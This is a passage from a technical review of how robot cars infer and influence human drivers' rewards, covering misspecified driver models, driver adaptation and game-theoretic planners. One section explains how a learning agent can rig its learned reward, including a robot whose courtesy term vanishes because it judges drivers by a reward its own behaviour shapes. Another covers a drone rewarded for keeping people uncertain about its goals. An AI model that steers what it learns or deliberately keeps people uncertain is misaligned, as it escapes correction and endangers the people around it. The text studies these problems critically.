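Recordings of ordinary traffic with no robot present would help determine v0, but a robot's own data can't do this directly. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) measures a robot car's influence as the difference between predictions of a driver's path with and without the robot. But the robot is present in all the training and test scenarios, so the data don't include what the driver would have done without it.

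### When the driver expects something else

Drivers respond to what they think the robot is about to do, which may differ from what it does. The planner assumes that the driver knows its plan. Suppose instead that drivers brace for 1.5 times the actual intrusion, perhaps because they don't trust robot cars. A driver with s = 0.5 then has an average speed of

v = 1 − 0.5·(1.5a) = 1 − 0.75a

If we assume in the fit that the driver knows the robot's plan, we get s = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The ratio w2/w1 is then 3 instead of 1, as if the driver cared three times as much about making room as about keeping up their speed.

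The predicted speeds are still right. If the robot moves over by 0.25, the fitted model predicts 0.8125, and the driver drives at 0.8125. The robot's plan is also right for as long as drivers go on bracing. The reward is wrong wherever engineers use it for something else:

- **Courtesy.** Suppose that the driver's two weights add up to 50. When the robot moves over by 0.25, the driver really loses 0.98, but according to the fitted reward they lose only 0.59. A courtesy term would undervalue the driver's inconvenience by 40%.
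- **A car that signals its plan.** If a display shows drivers exactly how far the robot will move, they stop bracing. When the robot moves over by 0.4, the model predicts a speed of 0.7, but the driver slows only to 0.8.
- **The robot's own driving.** Some companies use learned rewards to make their cars drive like people. With this reward, a car that knew exactly how far another was moving over would slow down by half as much again as the person would have.

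Varying a does not correct this error, because every recording depends only on the product of s and the bracing factor. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result about people who use AI systems. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed with different probabilities, but notices a success only with fixed probability p and mistakes a failure for a success with fixed probability q. The user therefore treats an option whose true chance of success is μ exactly as a user who sees outcomes correctly would treat an option whose chance is pμ + q(1 − μ). An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish these two users, however long they watch.

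Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help. If the system makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. But this test cannot detect a fixed distortion that only hides successes, because a user with that distortion sees the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. An intervention is useful only if the competing explanations predict different responses to it.

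For the bracing driver, the robot would therefore have to change the driver's expectations separately from its own actions. It could, for example, compare the driver's speed during the manoeuvre with their speed after the robot has stopped moving sideways and the driver can clearly see its position. If the robot holds still at a = 0.4, a driver who slowed to 0.7 while bracing should settle at 0.8, and the robot can work out the bracing factor from the difference.

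Engineers could also model the driver's forecast of the robot's plan. In one of the models that Dragan describes, people expect a robot to act approximately rationally, so the probability they assign to a plan rises exponentially with its score under the reward they believe the robot has. When fitting the driver's reward, engineers could average over these forecasts instead of assuming that the driver knows the plan. They would then also have to estimate what drivers believe about the robot.

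Dragan's group has also made robots easier to predict by having them choose plans whose first few steps make the rest obvious, even if another plan would be more efficient. The group's user studies suggest that people find it easier to coordinate with such robots. A car that drove this way would make the planner's assumption closer to true, which may be easier than modelling every driver's suspicions.

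People may also behave differently if they know that a robot is learning from them. Dragan compares an expert with a teacher in a small world with two high-reward places. The expert goes straight to the nearer one, so the robot has trouble working out that the other is just as good. The teacher visits both, and a robot that assumed the teacher was simply trying to get the highest reward would misinterpret the detour.

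### When the robot misjudges the driver's options

A robot can also be wrong about what the driver could have done. Suppose a driver with s = 0.5 would slow to 0.8 when the robot moves over by 0.4, but slows only to 0.9 because a truck close behind makes it unsafe to go slower. If the fit leaves out the truck, it gives s = 0.25, half the true value. The robot may itself stop somebody from changing lanes by driving alongside them. If the fit leaves this out, the robot will infer that they preferred to stay in their lane.

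Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this error in simulated grid worlds. They give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because he never noticed a cheaper packet. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy packaging and paying more.

They compared five kinds of mistake, with 24 tests of each, and measured how much true reward a robot lost by learning from the wrong set of options. The median loss was zero for every kind. The average loss was also close to zero if the best option was available to the person and the robot knew it. The average loss was 0.23 if the robot's list contained everything the person could do, plus something better that the person couldn't do. The driver with a truck behind them is in this situation.

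The average loss rose to 2.06 when the robot's list included a better option that the person didn't have and omitted some that they did have. The person's choice could then be the worst on the robot's list, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short. This seems sensible for driving, although a list that is too long can still halve the estimate of s, as in the truck example.

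Theory doesn't settle how much a wrong model of the person usually matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also proves that the average error is small under some assumptions. The average-error result may not apply to a robot that chooses its own data, because its planner can keep leading it to the same uninformative situation.

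### Could a robot benefit from distorting what it learns?

Sadigh's planner has no incentive to deliberately distort its estimate of the driver's reward. It maximises a fixed reward over a short horizon, and its calculations don't include the next time the driver's reward is refitted. A robot would have an incentive if its own reward included the learned one, as happens with a courtesy term, and it planned far enough ahead to take its own learning into account.

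Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. In their framework, a learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of everything the agent has done and observed. They define two properties:

- A process is *unriggable* if the expected value of the learned reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
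- A process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts about the environment. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each reward function R in each possible environment μ, and the agent's probability for R must be the average of these, weighted by how likely each environment is given what the agent has seen.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A partial converse is that any unriggable process has the same expected rewards, and therefore the same optimal behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process, possibly on a larger set of environments.

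Armstrong and colleagues prove that if a learning process is riggable, its reward functions can be relabelled (by an affine map) so that the agent's optimal policy is certain to do worse than some other policy, under every reward function the agent might learn. If the process is not riggable, no such relabelling exists.

They demonstrate these problems in a small simulated world, where an agent can collect money, worth 10 if its correct career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its correct career is medicine. It learns which career is correct by asking a parent. When both parents would say medicine, the agent learns not to ask. Because it hasn't asked, it stays uncertain and takes the money, which it values at 4.9, but its reward under the correct career is −0.1. When the mother would say banking and the father medicine, the agent makes a detour to ask the mother, although it already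 knows her answer.

By these definitions, a fit that leaves out the robot's action is riggable, because the preferred speed it returns, 1 − 0.5a, depends on what the robot does. The courteous robot described earlier added twice the driver's reward to its own and moved over by 0.125 instead of 0.25. If it instead judges the driver's loss by the reward that engineers will fit after the encounter, the courtesy penalty is always zero, because any speed it forces on the driver will become the fitted preferred speed. The robot then goes back to 0.25, and the driver loses 0.031, as if the robot had no courtesy term.

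Bayesian learning about fixed weights is uninfluenceable when it correctly includes the robot's action, meaning that the robot can't steer its estimate. This doesn't ensure that the robot learns. For example, a robot that stays at a = 0 never improves its estimate of s.

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a correction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent aims for the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. For the robot car, the default could be to stay in its lane. The robot would then use a preferred speed of 1, however far it actually moved over and however much it slowed the driver down. In their simulations, an agent with this correction went directly to the stethoscope when both parents would have said medicine, and got a reward of 0.9.

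A robot car can't easily work out what the driver would have done under the default, because a recording of a merge doesn't show it. Staying in lane is also a poor default for learning s, because all drivers with the same preferred speed then look alike. If the robot's default were instead to move over by various amounts, set in advance, drivers' behavior would reveal both their preferred speed and their response to the robot. Sadigh's scripted cars came close to this.

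## What happens when drivers adapt over repeated encounters?

So far, each driver has had one reward and one way of responding to the robot. But a commuter who meets the same company's cars every day can learn how they behave. The cars presumably all run the same planner, so the commuter can apply what they learned from one car to the next.

### One change, three explanations

Suppose a robot car always backs off when a driver refuses to make room. In the first week, a driver slows to 0.8 of their preferred speed when the robot moves over by 0.4. A few months later, the same driver slows only to 0.95 of their preferred speed for the same move.

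The driver's preferences may have changed. They may care less about making room, perhaps because they have come to resent robot cars. Or their preferences may be the same, but they now believe that the robot will probably back off. Or they may have settled on a new strategy, such as easing off by 5% and carrying on, which they keep using because it has worked, without thinking about what this particular car will do.

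Recordings of the same robot can't decide between these explanations. Let q be the probability that the driver gives to the robot returning to its lane instead of staying at a. A driver who maximises their expected reward then chooses

v = 1 − s(1 − q)a

A speed of 0.95 at a = 0.4 means that s(1 − q) = 0.125. This could mean that the driver still expects the robot to stay (q = 0) and s has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125, or that s is still 0.5 and q has risen from 0 to 0.75. Varying a would show whether the driver follows a fixed rule of easing off by 5%, but it would not separate s from q. The same problem arose with the bracing driver, but here the driver's expectations change with experience.

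The explanations lead to different predictions if the company updates the car so that it no longer backs off. A driver whose wants have changed will go on slowing only to 0.95. A driver whose beliefs have changed will return to 0.8 as they learn that the car now stays put. A driver with a fixed rule may keep to it for longer, then abandon it after a near miss. How the driver treats human-driven cars is less conclusive. A driver who still makes room for them may think that people won't back off, or may resent only robots.

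### Drivers learn to get past the robot

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner like Sadigh's over repeated encounters. The planner's reward was minus the driver's speed, with a penalty for collisions, so it tried to slow people down. Forty-five people watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Everybody had 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout.

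Online participants passed the robot significantly more often in the final encounter than in the first, and simulator drivers got significantly further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). The online change was not significant at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded to begin with. Participants had practised without the robot until they reached expert-level scores, so better car control is unlikely to explain the results.

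Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding crashes, and the scoring never changed. Their driving is therefore more likely to have changed because of new beliefs or strategies than because of new preferences, although some people may have started to enjoy beating the robot. An IRL program given only the driving data could still fit the change by lowering the reward weight on keeping clear of the robot.

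A robot car's influence on drivers might fade more slowly on real roads. This robot was designed mainly to slow people down, so they had every reason to defeat it, and they lost only points if they crashed.

For later simulations, Sagheb and colleagues trained one model to imitate how the simulator drivers behaved in their first four highway encounters and another to imitate their behavior in the last four. In effect, this treats the same people as two kinds of driver, and neither model predicts when a driver will change from the early behavior to the later behavior.

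### Planning for the driver's adaptation

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, propose that the robot should predict how the human will adapt and plan for it. They call a robot's policy influential if the robot expects more total reward than under its initial policy and the human follows a different policy from their baseline. This definition excludes some changes that the robot causes, such as when repeated merges make a driver more aggressive and lower the robot's expected reward.

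Their model of the human has three parts:

u_H(t) = π(x(t), z(t))

z(t+1) = g(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t), z(t), ψ(t))

ψ(t+1) = h(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t), ψ(t))

Here z is the driver's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and π gives the action that follows from it. The function g describes short-term changes in strategy, and ψ represents the rules behind them. For example, a driver may at first become defensive whenever the robot merges in front of them. The function h describes how the rules change. After many merges, the driver may start speeding up to keep the robot out.

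The robot can see x but not z or ψ, so it keeps a belief about them and plans over all three. The planning problem is therefore a POMDP. An exact solution would account for how a merge today affects the driver's response next month.

An example with two encounters shows how drivers' adaptation changes the robot's plan. Suppose the robot's reward in each encounter is −a² − v, and the driver's willingness to yield, s, starts at 0.5 but falls by as much as the robot moves over the first time. A robot that plans for one encounter at a time moves over by 0.25 and then by 0.125, and its total reward is 0.078 higher than if it had stayed out of the way. A robot that plans for both moves over by 0.167 each time, and its total reward is 0.083 higher than if it had stayed out of the way. It does better because it intrudes less at first, which leaves the driver more willing to make room later. If each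 intrusion instead made drivers more willing to yield, a robot that plans for both encounters would intrude more at first.

Sagheb and colleagues derive earlier planners as simplifications of this model. Sadigh's planner follows if z is the robot's coming plan, the driver is assumed to see it, and ψ is dropped. This leaves the nested optimisation, with nothing hidden from the robot. Other planners learn a hidden strategy and how it changes between encounters, but keep ψ fixed. They also assume that the robot will discover the hidden values at the next step, so gathering information has no benefit in their calculations.

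These derivations explain why earlier planners don't anticipate adaptation. They are weaker evidence that the framework describes people correctly, because g and h can be almost any functions. Engineers still have to decide what z and ψ stand for. In one of the simulations, ψ is the driver's strategy, either leading or following. In an experiment with a drone, z is the person's reward and ψ is their belief about the drone's reward. The framework can therefore represent all three explanations for why the driver stops yielding, but it doesn't determine which is correct.

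### Keeping people uncertain

Sagheb and colleagues first tested the framework on a simulated driver who starts as a follower. This driver begins to lead if the robot has merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters, and goes back to following after a crash. Over 100 encounters, the new planner slowed the driver more than the Stackelberg planner did and had fewer collisions. But the new planner's model allowed for this switch between leading and following, so the simulation does not test how well it handles adaptation its designers did not foresee.

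Twenty people then drove in a simulator against three planners: the Stackelberg planner, the same planner with random noise added to its actions, and the new planner. Each person met each planner 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. People made less progress against the new planner than against either of the others (p < 0.001 in both settings). The new planner had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy planner on the highway. People found it harder to predict than the others and felt they had to change their driving more.

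This is good evidence that the new planner had more influence overall. But the statistical tests compare averages over all encounters, so they do not directly test whether its influence faded more slowly. In the paper's example trajectories, the car using the new planner was still crossing the intersection first after 30 encounters.

The drone experiment first appeared in the 2022 paper. Eleven people walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path, 25 times with each of two planners. The Stackelberg drone always retreated when the person came within a fixed distance. The other drone got extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about its goals, so it sometimes retreated early and sometimes late. It spent significantly less time retreating than the Stackelberg drone. The Stackelberg drone retreated for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, possibly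 because people had learned its pattern, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

The drone kept people uncertain about whether it would try to avoid a collision. This is a poor strategy on the road, where other drivers need to know whether a car will stop. It also conflicts with work by Dragan's group on making robots easier to predict. A planner could keep some influence over other drivers by varying its timing within limits that everyone would recognise as safe, but these experiments did not test how much influence would remain.

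### Learning how people learn

Instead of choosing rules for how people adapt, engineers can fit them to data. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, treat a person's learning as a dynamical system. Its state is the person's internal model, θ, which can stand for their reward weights, their goal or their understanding of how the robot moves. The person acts according to the maximum entropy formula for their current θ, sees what happens, and updates it:

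θ(t+1) = f(θ(0), everything the person has seen and done so far)

A transformer, a type of neural network, represents f. The recordings contain people's actions but not θ, so a program fits the model by searching for the network weights and starting θ that make the recorded actions most probable.

Every change in θ gives the person a new best policy, so an exact fit would have to solve a new planning problem at every time step. Tian and colleagues avoid this by making the physics linear and the person's reward quadratic. The Riccati equation, a standard matrix equation, then gives the best policy, and the person's actions follow a normal distribution, as in the running example. The whole calculation is differentiable, so the program can improve the network by gradient steps.

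The robot includes θ in the state of its planning problem, so it chooses actions that change the person's mind if this raises its reward. In one simulation, a robot arm got simulated people to put an object in a different tray. The robot was rewarded only for completing the task and intervening as little as possible, so its influence on people's choices was emergent. The simulation assumed that the robot knew which tray was right.

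The user study used a real robot arm rather than a car. People steered the arm towards four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software made the arm drift to one side. Twelve people provided recordings to fit the model, and ten others tried the arm with and without teaching. The teaching robot blended its own commands with the person's. At first it exaggerated the drift, which made the drift easier to learn.

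People's own commands were closer to optimal with the teaching robot (p = 0.001), but they did not report performing better or understanding the arm better. A questionnaire might therefore miss learning that shows up in behaviour. People may have noticed no difference because each attempt lasted only about a minute. The robot was still teaching while the researchers took their measurements, so the study does not show how well people steered after the teaching stopped.

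If a driver stops yielding, such a fit would show a driver who cares less about making room if engineers use θ for reward weights, or one who has learned that the robot backs off if they use it for the driver's beliefs about how the robot moves. Tian and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their simulations, where a person whose reward seems to change might instead have a fixed reward and changing subgoals. They also say that cars would need a method that isn't limited to linear physics and quadratic rewards.

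### Do people behave differently around real robot cars?

The most direct evidence on merging comes from recordings made by Waymo's robot cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases in which a driver cut in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in which a driver cut in front of a human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres for the Waymos and 9.57 metres for the human-driven cars. When the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

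| Gap when cutting in | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 metres | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 metres or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

Drivers left moderately short gaps in front of a Waymo more often, but very short ones less often. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that some drivers exploit the car's caution, while others think the risk is lower because the car brakes reliably. In both cases, drivers have changed their beliefs about the car, but not necessarily what they want.

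The two cars' relative speed could also explain the gaps. The driver cutting in was typically going faster than the car behind, by a median of 6.9 km/h when that car was a Waymo and 3.8 km/h when it was not. A driver who is pulling away can safely accept a shorter gap, and the comparison at similar speeds did not adjust for this difference. Waymos also tend to leave more room ahead, which may have affected the gaps.

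The comparison also doesn't show change over time. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, when most drivers had probably encountered few robot cars, so these drivers may have been acting on what they had heard about Waymos.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used the same dataset to study 7,636 lane changes. They estimated what each party gains from cooperating, then used an evolutionary model to simulate how behaviour would change. In the model, cooperation increased over repeated lane changes, whatever the share of robot cars, which is the opposite of what happened in the simulator study. But they did not observe drivers over time. They also warn that the dataset has inaccuracies and present the work mainly as a method.

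The field experiments that Chung and colleagues review are small and have mixed results. In a test with 18 people, Soni and colleagues found that drivers accepted smaller gaps around a robot car but followed it no differently from a human-driven one. Zhao and colleagues found that drivers responded differently only when they could see that the car was automated. This suggests that the drivers were reacting to their beliefs or feelings about robot cars, and not just to how the car moved.

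In research on following distances, a change in drivers' beliefs can also easily look like a change in their preferences. Wen, Jian and He (2023), in *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, applied IRL to 201 recordings of people following a Waymo and compared them with 1,250 of people following human-driven cars. They concluded that drivers have different preferences behind robot cars. But their reward depends only on speed, distance, relative speed and acceleration, not on what the driver expects the car ahead to do. A driver who keeps a different gap because they trust a Waymo to brake smoothly will therefore appear to have different preferences. The size of the change is also unclear, since the average time gap in these recordings was 2.46 seconds behind Waymos and 2.48 seconds behind human-driven cars.

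The evidence on pedestrians is mixed too, and much of it concerns what people say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes a survey of 493 people in Australia by Zhao and colleagues (2022), who found that people said they were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of a robot car than a human driver. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reports an experiment by Rothenbucher and colleagues (2016), who observed how people behaved around a car that seemed to have no driver. Most stepped out in front of it without hesitation, but they were more careful if it drove aggressively. The paper also cites a 2020 study that found no difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

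News reports include anecdotes about drivers who take advantage of robot cars or attack them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an SUV driver who cut off a Waymo and then reversed into it twice. It also counts 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. These numbers can't show that drivers have adapted without a comparable rate of rear-end crashes for human-driven cars, or for Waymos in earlier years.

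### Refitting the reward after drivers have adapted

A reward fitted to early encounters can mispredict later ones. In the example of the driver who stops yielding, the first week's recordings give s = 0.5. Months later, the planner still predicts a speed of 0.8 when the robot moves over by 0.4, but the driver goes at 0.95. If the driver's speed must be below 0.9 for a safe merge, the plan fails.

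Refitting to the later recordings corrects the prediction, but the new reward may be wrong. Suppose the driver still wants the same things and q has risen to 0.75. A fit that assumes the driver expects the robot to stay will return s = 0.125. If the two weights add up to 50, moving over by 0.4 and staying there seems to lower the driver's reward by only 0.875. The actual loss is at least 2, so a courtesy term based on the refitted reward would undercount it by more than half.

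The refit also changes the robot's behavior: with the reward −a² − v, it would move over by 0.0625 instead of 0.25. Drivers might see this as further evidence that robot cars give way, and the next refit could then return an even lower s. This problem would differ from the biases that arise when the driver stays the same, because drivers would learn something new from each version of the planner.

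A simulator study gives some support for this concern. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether the robot car yielded, did not yield or responded to them. A driver model fitted to encounters with a car that yields may therefore predict poorly how people will drive around one that doesn't.

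Engineers could use encounters between human drivers to estimate what drivers want, then use encounters with robot cars only to update q. This works if drivers want the same things around both kinds of car, which would not be true if they resented robots. A better test would be to record the same drivers for several months before and after an update that makes the robot cars less likely to back off. None of the road studies above followed individual drivers in this way.

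## What changes when the driver is modelled as a player who anticipates the robot?

A driver who has learned that robot cars back off can hold their speed until the robot yields. The best-response model rules this out because it assumes the driver responds to the robot's plan without trying to change it. Some planners instead treat the driver as a second player who also chooses actions for their effect on the robot.

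### When both cars plan to lead

Suppose the robot's reward is 1.5a − a² − a·v and the driver's two weights are both 1, so that s = 0.5. A robot that leads moves over by 0.5 and predicts that the driver will slow to 0.75. But the driver may know that the robot's best response to a speed v is a = (1.5 − v)/2, so the robot moves over less if the driver goes faster. A driver who plans for this chooses a speed of 0.9 and predicts that the robot will move over by only 0.3.

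| Who plans as the leader | Robot moves over by | Driver's speed | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| Driver | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Neither (Nash equilibrium) | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.111 | −0.056 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.17 |

If both plan as leaders, each relies on the other to give way, and both get their lowest reward in the table.

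Replanning does not always help, because the robot can make the same wrong prediction at every step. Fisac and colleagues simulated a robot car that planned two seconds ahead as it approached another car from behind. The other driver stayed at 24 m/s whatever the robot did. At every step, the robot predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The driver never did, and the robot had to brake abruptly.

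### Fixed plans and plans that react

Game theorists distinguish two kinds of strategy for a game that lasts several steps. An open-loop strategy is a list of actions that a player fixes at the start. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives an action for every situation on the road, such as slowing down whenever the other car is partly in the lane.

Suppose the merge takes two steps. The robot moves over in the first step, and the driver picks a speed in the second, when they can see where the robot is. If both players use open-loop strategies, the robot treats the driver's speed as fixed, so it gains nothing by moving over further to slow them down. The equilibrium is the Nash row of the table, with a = 0.333 and v = 0.833. If the driver uses the feedback rule v = 1 − 0.5a, the robot accounts for the driver's reaction to its position and moves over by 0.5.

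Sadigh's robot does this too, but its model of the driver is less believable because it requires the driver to know the robot's plan in advance. A driver with a feedback rule only has to see where the robot is. In a longer game, the robot has a feedback rule too, so the driver can also act to influence what the robot does next.

Feedback strategies are harder to compute because the planner needs an action for every state, not just the states it expects to reach. Most planners therefore look for open-loop equilibria. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* describes these as suitable for short interactions that need no replanning. A car can recompute an open-loop equilibrium at every step, but each new plan still assumes that nobody will react to later events.

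### A coarse game that guides a detailed planner

Fisac and colleagues compute feedback strategies by simplifying the physics. They argue that a planner doesn't need an exact model of steering to work out who will yield over the next few seconds. Their method has a strategic part that runs in advance and a tactical part that runs in the car.

1. They reduce the eight numbers that describe both cars to three: how far ahead the robot is, its sideways position, and the difference in speed. Time advances in ten steps of half a second.
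2. They divide these three numbers into a grid of 101 × 17 × 43 points, or 73,831 states.
3. A program works backwards from the last step. In every state, and for every robot action, it computes how good each response would be for the driver, including the value of the state it leads to. The exponential rule from maximum entropy IRL turns these values into probabilities.
4. The program averages the robot's reward over the driver's responses, keeps the robot's best action, and stores its value in a table.
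5. On the road, the tactical planner optimises the next half second with detailed physics. It adds the stored value of the state in which its plan ends.

The robot still leads in the strategic game, but only for one step at a time. The driver sees the robot's current action but not its later ones. When valuing an action, the driver also considers how the robot will react in later steps, so they may hold their speed now to make the robot give way later.

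Fisac and colleagues compared the full method with the tactical planner on its own in three simulated manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | With strategic values |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead of the driver | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
| Merge, starting behind the driver | Overtakes but doesn't merge | Overtakes and merges |
| Overtake, starting in the driver's lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lane, overtakes and moves back in front |

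While overtaking, the robot reached 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed. A larger grid of 226,800 states lets the driver change lanes too. With this grid, the robot instead began by driving up close behind the driver, because the strategic game predicted that the driver would do better by moving aside. If the driver stayed, the robot changed lanes itself. Many drivers would find this emergent influence unpleasant. Fisac and colleagues reply that solving the game does not in itself make a robot aggressive, since designers can include other people's comfort in its reward.

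The robot was also more cautious when its model of the driver was less certain. It overtook when the rationality parameter in the exponential rule was 1, but stayed behind when the parameter was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver was more likely to cause a collision.

Since a longer horizon alone did not let the tactical planner overtake, these results suggest that modelling the driver's reactions matters. But the driver was a program that correctly predicted what the robot would do in the next half second. Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the robot got in front of the driver, and the robot's reward favoured being ahead. The comparison therefore shows that the robot became better at achieving its objective, but its safety around real people remains untested. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so the researchers considered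 only two.

### Approximating an equilibrium with simpler games

Another way to find feedback strategies is to search only near one predicted trajectory, which avoids the grid. In 2020, Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, including Dragan, published a method of this kind called iterative linear-quadratic games. It works because a game is easy to solve if the physics is linear and every player's cost is quadratic.

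Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, use a version of it to simulate traffic:

1. Start from a guess at every car's controls, and simulate where the cars would go.
2. Near these trajectories, approximate the physics by linear equations and each driver's cost by a quadratic.
3. Work backwards from the last time step. At each step, solve one set of linear equations for all the drivers' feedback rules together.
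4. Move every car's plan part of the way towards this solution. Repeat from step 2 until the plans stop changing.

In the running example, both rewards are already quadratic, so one round is enough. The robot's reward has zero slope when 2a + v = 1.5, and the driver's reward has zero slope when 0.5a + v = 1. Subtracting the equations gives 1.5a = 0.5, so the Nash equilibrium is a = 0.333 and v = 0.833.

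Khakpour and colleagues checked the solutions by fixing every other driver's plan and letting one driver optimise again. Where the method had converged, 93–94% of drivers could not reduce their cost by more than 1%. Unoptimised code took about 1.9 seconds on average to solve a game with two vehicles and 10.4 seconds with four. This is fast enough for many simulations but too slow for a car that replans ten times a second.

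The method finds one equilibrium near its starting guess, and a different guess may lead to one where the cars go in the opposite order. A simulator only needs a plausible order, but a robot still has to work out which equilibrium the driver has in mind.

*A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* addresses another weakness, the assumption that everybody optimises perfectly. It adds a penalty for departing from a reference style of behaviour and increases the penalty in risky situations. This keeps the computed strategies closer to the reference behaviour, but they are realistic only if the reference behaviour is realistic.

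### Estimating everybody's rewards together

An equilibrium planner needs the driver's reward. Ordinary IRL estimates one driver's reward while treating the other cars' movements as fixed. An inverse game instead estimates the rewards of several agents from a recording of all of them, assuming that their joint behaviour is an equilibrium.

Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues published a method in 2023 that works even if the recording is noisy and incomplete. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, describe how it works:

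1. Write down each agent's cost function, with unknown parameters θ such as weights or goals.
2. Write down the KKT conditions for each agent's best trajectory, holding the others' trajectories fixed. An open-loop Nash equilibrium satisfies all these conditions at once.
3. Specify what the sensors measure and how noisy they are. They might record positions but not speeds, for example.
4. Search for the parameters and trajectories that make the measurements most probable, considering only those that satisfy all the conditions.

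Earlier methods measured how far the recorded trajectories were from satisfying the conditions, so they required data on every state and control. Here, we can use the conditions to infer values that were not recorded. Suppose a camera shows that a merging car moved over by 0.333, but not the speed of the driver behind it. If we know that the merging car's reward is 1.5a − a² − a·v, we can use its condition, 2a + v = 1.5, to calculate that the driver's speed was 0.833. The driver's condition, v = 1 − s·a, then gives s = 0.5.

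The estimate of the missing speed is only as reliable as the assumption about the equilibrium. If the merging car was leading, the same position would imply a driver speed of 0.917 and s = 0.25.

### What Bayesian inverse games add

Peters and colleagues' method returns a single estimate, even when several would explain the recording equally well. Jain and colleagues (who include Peters) give the example of a car approaching an intersection that may turn left or go straight. Until the car begins to turn, its movements fit both goals, and the method may estimate that it will go straight. A robot that relies on this estimate can commit to crossing and detect too late that the other car is turning across its path.

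A Bayesian inverse game estimates a probability for every possible θ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of θ given the observations y is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y)

Nobody knows the prior p(θ) in advance, and p(y) is an integral over every possible θ, with a game to solve for each one. Jain and colleagues therefore train a neural network, called a variational autoencoder, to approximate the answer. Training repeats four steps:

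1. An encoder network reads the last 15 time steps of the interaction and outputs a normal distribution over a hidden variable z.
2. A decoder network turns a sample of z into game parameters, in this case the position that the other car is heading for.
3. A game solver computes the equilibrium trajectories for these parameters.
4. The program compares these trajectories with the recorded ones and adjusts both networks to improve the match. It also penalises z for straying too far from a standard normal distribution.

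The program computes how the equilibrium changes with θ by implicitly differentiating the KKT conditions, as Sadigh's planner does with the driver's best response. The recordings don't need labels for the other car's true goal. After training, the robot can estimate goals without the solver, drawing 1,000 samples of θ in about 7 milliseconds.

Jain and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials at an intersection. The other car was equally likely to turn left or go straight. These were the collision rates when it turned left:

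| How the robot estimates the other car's goal | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, planning for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Bayesian, planning for the most likely goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Random draw from the learned prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

A "collision" here means that the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true goal. Maximum likelihood did hardly better than drawing a goal at random without looking at the other car. Starting its search from the learned prior helped only a little, with collision rates of 16.28% and 6.03%. The Bayesian methods' advantage over maximum likelihood is clearly not due to chance. The difference between the two Bayesian methods might be due to chance when the other car arrives first, because the rates in that column correspond to 0, 1, 22 and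 23 collisions in 129 trials.

The robot can also use the distribution to see what it hasn't learned. In a second simulation, one car followed another on a single-lane road, and the network estimated the speed the rear driver wanted. The estimate was precise when the rear driver was free to go at that speed, but when the front car was holding them up, the distribution stayed broad, with two peaks close to the prior. A robot in front of this driver would know that it had to speed up or move aside to learn more.

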